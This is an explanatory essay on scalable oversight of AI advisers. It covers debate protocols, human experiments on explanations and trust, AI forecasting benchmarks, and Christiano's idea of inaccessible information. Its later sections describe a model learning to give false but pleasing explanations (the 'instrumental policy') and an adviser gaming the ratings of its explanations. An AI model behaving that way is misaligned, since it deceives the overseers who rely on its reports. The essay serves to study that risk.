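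Suppose the prover offers an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can assign a probability of 0% to the main claim and 90% to each sub-claim. These figures are consistent if it also assigns 100% to the claim that exactly one sub-claim is false. The prover has to pick a sub-claim and bet that 90% is either too high or too low. If it bets "too low", it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so it gains nothing on average, and the estimator has defeated the argument without locating the error.

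Brown-Cohen and colleagues need a condition called stability to prove that an honest prover can also win. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. In their example, a drug counts as effective if most studies are favourable, and two-thirds are. At least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is four. An argument that needs all fifty of its sub-claims to be right has a ρ of 50, so a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

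Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a true fifty-link story by saying that exactly one link is false and that each is 98% likely to be true. Each figure would be only two percentage points too low, so the prover would have very little to dispute. An honest estimator would say the same thing about an obfuscated argument with fifty links.

With stability, the method has two guarantees:

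- If the prover can answer every sub-claim it raises and its argument is stable, honesty earns it at least a certain average score, whatever the estimator does.
- Whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator with roughly comparable computing power can limit the prover's average score according to how often its answers are right. This holds even if the arguments are unstable.

A prover that wants a high score should therefore answer correctly on all but a small share of questions. (The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, which the authors have since corrected by changing the definition of stability.)

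In an online discussion of the method, one commenter doubted that it solves the original problem of accepting honest long arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. The method rejects both if they are unstable. That is safe, but the council would lose any good proposal whose only explanation is long and unstable. The objection seems right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The estimator must also have roughly the same knowledge as the prover, which is a reasonable assumption for two copies of one model but not for a weak model facing a strong one. Even then, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, and its upper limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q sub-claims. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. Developers would have to hope that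 ordinary training finds a good estimator with fewer resources.

Stability may be easier to get in forecasting than in mathematics. A proof usually needs every step, so a sound proof with 1,000 steps is very unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical sub-claims, for instance in the proof language Lean, and using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. The council also loses less by rejecting a fragile causal story than it would by rejecting a sound proof, because a story that needs fifty links, each 99% likely, fails 39% of the time even if the adviser is honest. Engineering can be an exception. If a design needs fifty parts and each is 99.99% reliable, they all work 99.5% of the time, so it would be a mistake to reject the design for having many parts.

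### Checking at random when an argument is robust

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler method for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose both debaters agree that a claim stands if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the defender says that 66 meet that test. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet it, so at least 17 of the 66 must be bad. The opponent can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of choosing a bad one, without knowing which ones are bad.

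If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the defender loses. The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. It also determines how often the opponent should pick each sub-claim.

The defender then breaks the chosen sub-claim into smaller ones, and the debaters repeat this until they reach something a person can judge. If there are d rounds and none has a sensitivity above ρ, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. The debaters can raise this chance by running the debate many times.

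The fare cut suits this method well. The adviser's story depends on all four of its links, so choosing one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false link. If two-thirds of the relevant studies supposedly support each link, choosing a study has about the same chance of exposing a false claim about that link. Each debate therefore has about a 1 in 16 chance of catching a false story, and 72 debates, each requiring a person to judge one study, would catch it about 99% of the time. With fifty links instead of four, the chance per debate falls to about 1 in 200, and the council would need about 920 debates. Grouping the links into five stages of ten would make each round look less sensitive without changing the overall chance.

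The guarantees of Li and colleagues hold for each question separately, rather than only on average over many questions as in prover-estimator debate, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. They also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking people yes-or-no questions. Interactive proofs of counts avoid this limit because both sides have the whole formula, but nobody has a formula for what a person will think of a study. Like those proofs, random checks can't reveal an effect that the agreed rule leaves out, such as the service cuts.

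*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a single AI prover can be enough when a few wrong human answers wouldn't change the result, because the overseer can then spot-check the answers. It suggests adding this robustness by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five engineers are each independently wrong about a link 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if they all learned from the same faulty traffic model, the majority is wrong whenever the model is. Studies of tram lines can also share a flaw, such as when they all come from fast-growing cities.

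### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of this theory assumes that the judge's final answers are correct. That assumption is fairly safe for a step of arithmetic but much less safe for a question like "will people go back to driving if queues get shorter?"

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines how wrong verdicts affect training. In its model, nobody shows the debaters the true answers, so they have to learn from the verdicts both what convinces the judge and which answers are right. If they would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 5 and k is 20, that could mean something like 100 mistakes. In ordinary learning of this kind, where the system is told the answer after each question, 20 wrong labels would add only about 20 mistakes, plus a smaller term.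 These are worst cases, but they suggest that a council that often misjudges traffic questions could train a much worse adviser than the council's error rate would indicate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that the risk may be greater when the judge is a weaker AI model.

Lechner and colleagues also question whether debaters should always be opponents. They constructed a case in which opposed debaters can get half of the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to learn from the verdict rather than to win. But the model assumes that they share the goal of finding the right answer, which an overseer can't take for granted. Lechner and colleagues also argue that an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world than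 from greater computing power. That fits an adviser that has studied hundreds of cities better than the all-powerful debaters of the early theory.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can make accurate statements, win with the right answer and still steer what else the judge comes to believe. For example, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence chosen to suggest that neglect was the cause. This matters more for a causal explanation than for a proof, because the council will reuse what it believes about causes. If the council correctly rejects the tram line but now blames the bus company for the city's traffic, it may judge the next fare proposal badly.

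## Do explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Someone still has to decide which claims to believe, whether the council reads one adviser's account or a debate between two. Naming a cause can make a prediction more believable even when it can't make it more likely to come true.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. But any year with both events is also a year with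 a suspension, so both together can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In the best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller".

The students saw both statements, while each forecaster saw only one. The forecasters' answers therefore show that at least one group of them was wrong, but not which group. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of any way it could happen, much as the students and mechanics who saw a pruned fault tree neglected the missing branches. If so, the story about Poland might have corrected an estimate that was too low.

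Each step an adviser adds to a causal story may make it more convincing, even though each addition makes the whole story less likely to be true.

People can also convince themselves that an event is likely by explaining it. In a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues, students read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained an event in the patient's later life. The researchers then told them the event was made up, but the students still thought it more likely than people who hadn't explained it did.

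### Persuasion and discrimination

People can be right to become more confident after an explanation. If an adviser knows more than the people it advises, they should often change their minds. An explanation is persuasive if it leads people to accept more claims, whether true or false, and it improves discrimination if it helps them accept true claims and reject false ones.

Suppose the adviser makes 100 forecasts and half are right. Without explanations, the council accepts 30 of the 50 right forecasts and 25 of the 50 wrong ones, so it judges 55 correctly. If explanations raise these figures to 40 and 35, the council trusts the adviser more but still judges 55 correctly. If they instead lead it to accept 40 right forecasts and 15 wrong ones, it judges 75 correctly.

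Persuasion can look like better judgement when the AI is usually right. Suppose 90 of the 100 forecasts are right, and explanations make the council accept 90% of all forecasts, right or wrong, instead of 60%. The number it judges correctly rises from 58 to 82, although it is no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. It would have judged 90 correctly by accepting everything. To measure that ability, experimenters therefore need to look separately at how often people accept right forecasts and how often they accept wrong ones.

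Explanations can even make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to everyday questions, such as where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The language model GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. Arguments in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by almost half a point on a five-point scale but lowered the rating of right answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem less obvious. Across two sets of questions, the gap between right and wrong answers fell from 1.8 or 1.9 points to about 1. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change may have other causes.

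Those raters could already judge the answers well without help. An explanation might be more useful to an overseer with forecasts that it can't judge alone.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

By 2023, researchers had tested AI explanations on many tasks, with confusing results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed that the results were confusing because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, however faithfully it describes how the AI reached that answer. Even a justification invented afterwards can be very useful if the person can check it.

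Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the route to a certificate for a problem in NP.

Even a very unreliable AI can help people who can check its answers. In another of their examples, an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let a person recognise every correct answer. Someone who gets 80% right alone can accept those answers and judge the remaining images themselves, getting 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, right overall.

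Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people with AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They credit the explanations with this in five tasks, and judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in those five but in none of the other 24. Many of the explanations in those 24 tasks highlighted the words or facts that had most influenced the AI. For example, highlighting "the special effects wowed me" in a film review may show why a model called the review positive, but it doesn't let people verify that answer, because the reviewer might still have hated the film overall.

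This support is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld decided what counted as verifiable after the results were known. One of the five successes may also have another explanation. In that experiment, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who questioned a language model about hard multiple-choice questions did better than both the model and unassisted people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy requires no checking, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

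*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this more directly by varying how much work an explanation saved. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Half of the 340 participants in the first study also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the route as without it. On the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

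Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice about effort. Following the route through a small maze takes about as much work as solving the maze, so the explanation gives people no new reason to check, whereas on a large maze it saves them a long search. Their later studies fit this account: explanations that were easier to follow reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Blind trust therefore isn't inevitable, and a council may get more careful checking if it pays for it.

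But the explanations in the maze task were easy to check, because every wrong one contained a visible error. Fok and Weld describe a harder version, in which a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. Drawing a valid route to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. They expect this explanation wouldn't help, but showing the shortest route to each exit would. Even then, the person would have to trust that no shorter routes exist. The fare cut resembles this second maze. The adviser can give a sound explanation of one way cheaper fares would make trips faster, but the council needs to know about all the other ways the fare cut would affect trip times.

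Fok and Weld also point out that verification is of limited help when chance affects the outcome. The council might confirm everything the adviser says about fares and traffic and still not know what commutes will be like next year.

### Exam problems that the readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who, roughly like the council, could follow an explanation but couldn't easily produce the answer. The participants had finished high school and judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

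The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the AI's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments really help people tell right from wrong. Their figures give a more mixed picture:

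| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

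The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. It was highest when people saw no explanation, so these results don't support their statement that explanations increased false trust. Every kind of explanation also widened the difference between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did.

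The results for wrong answers give some support to their worry. People accepted 54% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with a one-sided argument and 47% with arguments for both sides. But each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54% to 47% is a difference of about seven judgements, which could easily be chance.

The one-sided arguments and the full reasoning seem mostly to have made people accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments seem to have helped them both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad proposal than to reject a good one.

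Asking people whether an explanation helped them turned out to be a poor way to judge it. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They rated the full reasoning helpful only 57% of the time. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. One plausible reason is that the reasoning was more muddled when the AI was wrong, which gave readers a clue. A clearer explanation of the same wrong answer would have removed that clue.

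### Why explanations helped on one test and not another

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment closer to forecasting than the exam problems, which a good enough student could solve, because the facts available didn't settle the answer. In one version, people saw a short list of facts about a student, such as study time, absences and past failures, and predicted whether the student would pass a course. In the other, they saw facts about an adult and predicted whether that person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's own predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time.

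The experiment had 320 participants, 40 in each of eight groups. For each of the two tasks, one group saw only the AI's predictions, and the other three also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

None of the explanations noticeably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an unplanned analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't make people follow the AI any more often than neutral ones did. They did make people slower to decide, perhaps because readers noticed the attempt to persuade them and spent time resisting it.

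By contrast, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit. They gave 80 university students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which asks people to analyse short arguments. The AI's suggested answers were right on six of the ten. All the students saw the suggestions, and three of the four groups of 20 saw something else as well:

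| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's stated probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than students who saw only its answers. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, students would have accepted more of its wrong answers too. Students who saw explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, while those who saw only its answers were less accurate than the AI. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

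Explanations had no comparable effect on visual puzzles. In another of these experiments, 27 students chose the missing piece of a pattern, saw the AI's choice, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's choice and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the choice, but rose from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. Explanations also produced no clear gain in accuracy in a second experiment with 100 students.

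Much of the contrast could be due to how easily people can check an explanation against the material in front of them. An LSAT question contains the whole argument, so if an explanation says that option C assumes something the passage never mentions, a person can check by rereading the passage. A verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to compare with the shapes. Rereading a list of facts about a student won't show whether the student passed.

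But this can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' explanations were about the same LSAT questions and helped much less. Those explanations came from an earlier experiment on logical-reasoning questions, which Fok and Weld had put among the tasks where people couldn't verify the AI's answer. If their account now also covers LSAT questions, it needs a rule for predicting what people will be able to check.

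Cohen and colleagues also asked the AI to briefly explain every answer option, not just the one it chose. Students may have benefited from comparing the options. If so, the task was closer to the maze with routes to all three exits. For example, they might have noticed that the AI's case for its own choice was weaker than its explanation of another. The experiment can't separate the effect of comparing options from the effect of checkability, and both may have helped.

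Whether a reader can check an explanation also depends on what the reader knows. A physics solution may contain everything needed to confirm it, but only for someone who knows which equation applies. In the fare cut example, a councillor can check the adviser's arithmetic and look up what happened to passenger numbers elsewhere, but can't check a claim that nothing else will affect commutes. The experiments give some reason to expect explanations to help with the arithmetic, but little reason to expect them to help with the claim about commutes.

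### Explanations of real forecasts

Forecasting tournaments come closer to the overseer's problem, because people make predictions, often explain them, and later find out what happened. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions covered world politics and economics, such as whether talks with North Korea would resume by a certain date.

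GPT-4o scored each explanation on 60 markers of good or bad reasoning, such as whether the forecaster had used statistics from similar past cases or had looked only for evidence on one side. A statistical model combined the scores into a single number. The researchers then compared that number with the forecast's accuracy relative to forecasts others had made on the same question shortly before.

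Human forecasters who had answered the same questions rated 5,190 of the explanations. They had guidelines describing good forecasting. Their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The score from the reasoning markers had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy for the same explanations.

The raters gave too much weight to length. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at 0.62 with its rating, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The raters also rewarded explanations with many facts and largely ignored extreme confidence, one of the best warning signs. An adviser that learned from such ratings would be rewarded for writing long, fact-filled explanations whether or not its forecasts were any good.

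The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human raters, who saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the forecaster's probability. Two of the markers with the most weight in the combined score were extreme confidence and whether the explanation matched the forecast, and both are easier to judge knowing the probability. The council would see the adviser's prediction, so it might do better than the raters.

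No method could achieve a very high correlation for single forecasts, because luck matters too much. If ten events each have a 10% chance, one of them will happen on average, and the people who correctly said "10%" will score poorly on that one.

Averaging over many forecasts by the same person reduces the effect of luck. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations each, human ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.40 and the markers at 0.50, a difference that might be due to chance. Ten of a person's explanations are therefore a much better guide to that person's accuracy than one explanation is to the accuracy of a single forecast. A track record is better still. In another comparison, forecasters' accuracy in the previous season correlated with their accuracy in the current one at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.55 for the markers.

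The low figure for human ratings may also be specific to that tournament. Karvetski and colleagues applied the same scoring model to 42,809 explanations from a newer forecasting study, whose questions were settled in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. This time the raters judged how helpful each explanation was for revising their own forecasts. Their ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly better than the markers' 0.16. The markers were still better at identifying accurate forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33 for the ratings. Length was the best single predictor of a high rating, so readers seem to like long explanations even when their ratings help predict accuracy.

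The markers were more useful for finding bad forecasts than for finding the best ones. In the original tournament, accuracy rose steeply with score within the lowest-scoring third of explanations, but only slightly beyond it. The pattern was starker for human ratings, which were unrelated to accuracy within the middle and top thirds. A council might therefore use explanations to throw out the worst forecasts, but it shouldn't read much into differences between good explanations.

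A causal story doesn't help people tell a right forecast from a wrong one either, because most explanations include one. GPT-4o classified 77% of the tournament explanations as using causal reasoning and only 19% as using statistical reasoning. Forecasters who considered only the case at hand, and not how often similar things had happened before, tended to be less accurate. The council would do well to ask what happened in other cities that halved their fares, even if every step in the adviser's story sounds right.

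These results come from forecasters who wanted to be accurate and had little to gain by misleading the reader. An agent rewarded for its ratings has more to gain by doing so. If the council started scoring explanations for statistical reasoning, the adviser could learn to add statistics to bad forecasts. Most of the tournament questions were also about whether something would happen, not what difference an action would make, which is harder to score even afterwards.

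### An overseer who expects the AI to be right

An overseer usually knows that the AI is good at the task, and people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Recchia and colleagues tested how much this matters when people are told only that an AI is correct most of the time but not always.

In their first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered first on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model was right on three of the four questions. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with it.

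Half of the participants had read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but made them less inclined to follow the AI. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the AI's answer would typically end at about 83% without the two arguments and about 74% with them. Those who had read both sides were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. They hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

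Some of the apparent successes weren't due to the overseer. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a person answered correctly although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20, the AI had given the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 40, the person had caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it said, or both. Looking for contradictions is a reasonable strategy, but it won't work against an AI that is consistently wrong or that hides its mistakes well.

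The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or roughly 16 hours per person. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and argument before they began, and the answer was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up that might show whether its answer was wrong. This group got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%, so neither was more accurate than somebody who had agreed with GPT-4 every time.

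Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This is discouraging for checking, because the participants had the internet, specific claims to investigate and plenty of time. They may have searched for support for the AI's answers and found enough to satisfy them. The lists of things to look up didn't solve this, perhaps because they came from the same model that had made the mistake. For each wrong answer, experts thought at least one suggestion was likely to help, but often fewer than half of the suggestions were.

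### Showing the case against

Psychologists have long suggested that people counter confirmation bias by considering the opposite. In a 1984 study by Charles Lord and colleagues, asking people to do this worked better than asking them to be fair and unbiased. A two-sided explanation gives people the opposite case, so they don't have to come up with it themselves. In a debate, a second AI also has a reason to make that case well.

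In all the experiments on people, reading the case against an answer made them more cautious, but it did not always help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the exam study, people who read arguments for both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. In the study of law, medicine and Lojban, the benefit appeared only where the AI was wrong. But when Palta and colleagues showed people arguments on both sides of the everyday questions, ratings of right answers fell by about 0.7 points while ratings of wrong answers barely changed. The gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.8 to 1.0 points on one set of questions and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the other.

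The difference may be due to what the readers already knew. People don't need help to decide whether a bedroom is a good place to listen to the radio, and an objection that the bedroom might be shared only adds doubt. But an objection may teach people who can't solve a physics problem something useful, such as which step to look at.

An AI can write an objection to any proposal, so the council learns very little from the fact that it wrote one. An objection like "Traffic is complicated and the forecast may not hold" applies to any fare cut. The council can check a more specific objection, such as "The bus company loses money on every passenger at the new fare, and its contract lets it cut services." If those facts are right, they are a reason to doubt the forecast of four minutes.

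When the adviser is usually right, caution can lead the council to reject many good proposals. Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 proposals, 900 of them good, and the council accepts good and bad ones at the rates from the exam study. With the full reasoning, it would approve 675 good proposals and 54 bad ones. With arguments on both sides, it would approve about 609 good and 47 bad, avoiding seven bad proposals but losing 66 good ones. Showing the case against would therefore be worthwhile only if approving a bad proposal did more than about nine times as much harm as losing a good one. That might be true of a tram line that the council can't unbuild, but probably not of a fare cut that it can reverse.

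## Predictions the AI can make but cannot explain

Hearing arguments for both sides helps the council only if the adviser can put its reasons into words. Christiano's second objection was that an agent may predict well from regularities spread across its training data, with no short causal explanation behind the prediction.

Suppose the adviser has learned 300 weak clues about how fare cuts turn out, such as the width of a city's side streets or the age of its buses. Each clue multiplies or divides the odds of success by only 1.02. If the clues are independent, and 200 favour the fare cut while 100 count against it, together they multiply the odds by 1.02<sup>100</sup>, or about 7.2, which would raise the adviser's estimate from 50% to 88%. If the adviser gives the council a short explanation that names four favourable clues, those four would raise a reader's estimate from 50% to only 52%.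 The other 36 percentage points come from clues the explanation leaves out.

A long list of weak clues would still be fairly easy to check. The forecast doesn't depend on any one clue, so the council could test a random sample, as the debaters did with the 99 published papers. But first the adviser would have to produce the list. Training has given it a large set of numbers that turn a city's records into a forecast. People may have no words for some of the patterns in those numbers, and learning to forecast doesn't teach the adviser to describe them.

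### Facts that training can't reach

In 2020 Christiano gave the name "inaccessible information" to facts that a model uses but that its developers have no reliable way to make it report. He counts a fact as accessible if the developers can get at it in one of two ways:

- They can check it directly, with the help of other accessible facts.
- It comes along with something they can check, because the simplest model that answers the checkable question correctly also answers this one.

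He gives pairs of questions in which the first is accessible and the second may not be:

| Accessible | Possibly inaccessible |
| --- | --- |
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does it have damage that is hard to see? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

Christiano doesn't know whether a model that predicts tomorrow's events could also predict next year's. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow were a complete physical simulation, developers could check the simulation against what happens tomorrow and then run it for longer. A model that relied on short-lived patterns would not extend to next year in the same way.

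He is more pessimistic about getting a model to describe Alice's thoughts. The model may need a detailed representation of them to predict her words, but it needs an extra mechanism to describe them to somebody else, and training it to predict her words does not develop that mechanism. Similarly, the council can eventually compare the adviser's forecasts with real commutes, but it cannot learn why the adviser made a forecast by measuring commutes.

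### How training can reward a made-up reason

Developers could still train the model to explain itself by rewarding correct answers to questions they can check and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. A model can earn that reward by reporting the information its predictions rely on, or by predicting which answer its trainers will like best. Christiano calls the second approach the instrumental policy. It gives true answers wherever the trainers can check, so it scores at least as well as honest reporting.

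A false explanation scores better than the true one when the true one looks wrong to the trainer. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an online guide to Christiano's idea, gives the example of a model that correctly predicts Bob will refuse ice cream today because it has learned that he refuses every third day. A trainer who doesn't know about this pattern would reward the explanation "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold", which is false but sounds more sensible.

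The instrumental policy may also be easier to learn. A model that already predicts what people will say only has to predict which answer would please them, while an honest model must also learn to put its knowledge into words. Training that favours simple solutions could therefore favour the dishonest policy.

The argument has gaps, as Christiano acknowledges. A weak model may not be able to predict which answers its trainers will approve. Honesty also takes a little less computation, because a model following the instrumental policy has to work out the truth and then choose what to say about it. According to *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Christiano later suggested changing the training to exploit such differences. People usually answer simple questions correctly, so a model that can already answer honestly needs less extra machinery to predict human answers, and training could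 favour honesty on that basis. Trainers could also use a more elaborate process to label the questions that people get wrong, and compare two answers only when they are confident which is better. Under that last rule, trainers would not have rejected the true account of Bob, provided they realised how little they knew about him.

### Forecasts of world events

This would matter less if AI systems predicted no better than the people overseeing them. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events.

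ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. On questions taken from prediction markets, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median of the whole group of superforecasters' predictions.

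The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the AIs keep changing while the superforecasters' performance is held fixed. Second, the market questions come with the market's own price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than that price and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number tested. A high score on those questions may therefore owe a good deal to the traders who set the price.

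A live contest between bots and human forecasters gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, whereas the gap in the second quarter of 2025 was about 20 points. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

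Both contests score only the probabilities, so a system could win with no explanation or with a false one. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes what a forecast with reasons looks like. The company FutureSearch's system put the chance of halving the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040 at 7%. It took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It gave four reasons:

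- Hundreds of different viruses cause colds.
- The project's timetable is tight.
- Few people would keep up a daily treatment for a mild illness.
- The country doesn't count colds well enough to show that they had halved.

A second AI system said 8.8% and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

A careful reader can learn something from those reasons. The last one, for example, makes a fall in colds harder to prove, but no less likely. It is also mildly reassuring that the three numbers are similar. But neither the agreement nor the sources show whether the four reasons produced the 7%, and nobody can score the forecast until 2040.

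The council needs a harder kind of forecast than these contests test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander separates three kinds of question. An ordinary question is whether commute times will fall next year. A conditional one is how likely they are to fall if the council halves fares. A causal one is what difference halving fares would make. The conditional and causal answers can be opposite. For example, cities might tend to halve fares when they are growing fast and their roads are filling up. An adviser could then be right that commutes usually get longer in cities that halve fares, even if every fare cut made commutes shorter than they would otherwise have been.

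Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real city.

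### Forecasts of experiments

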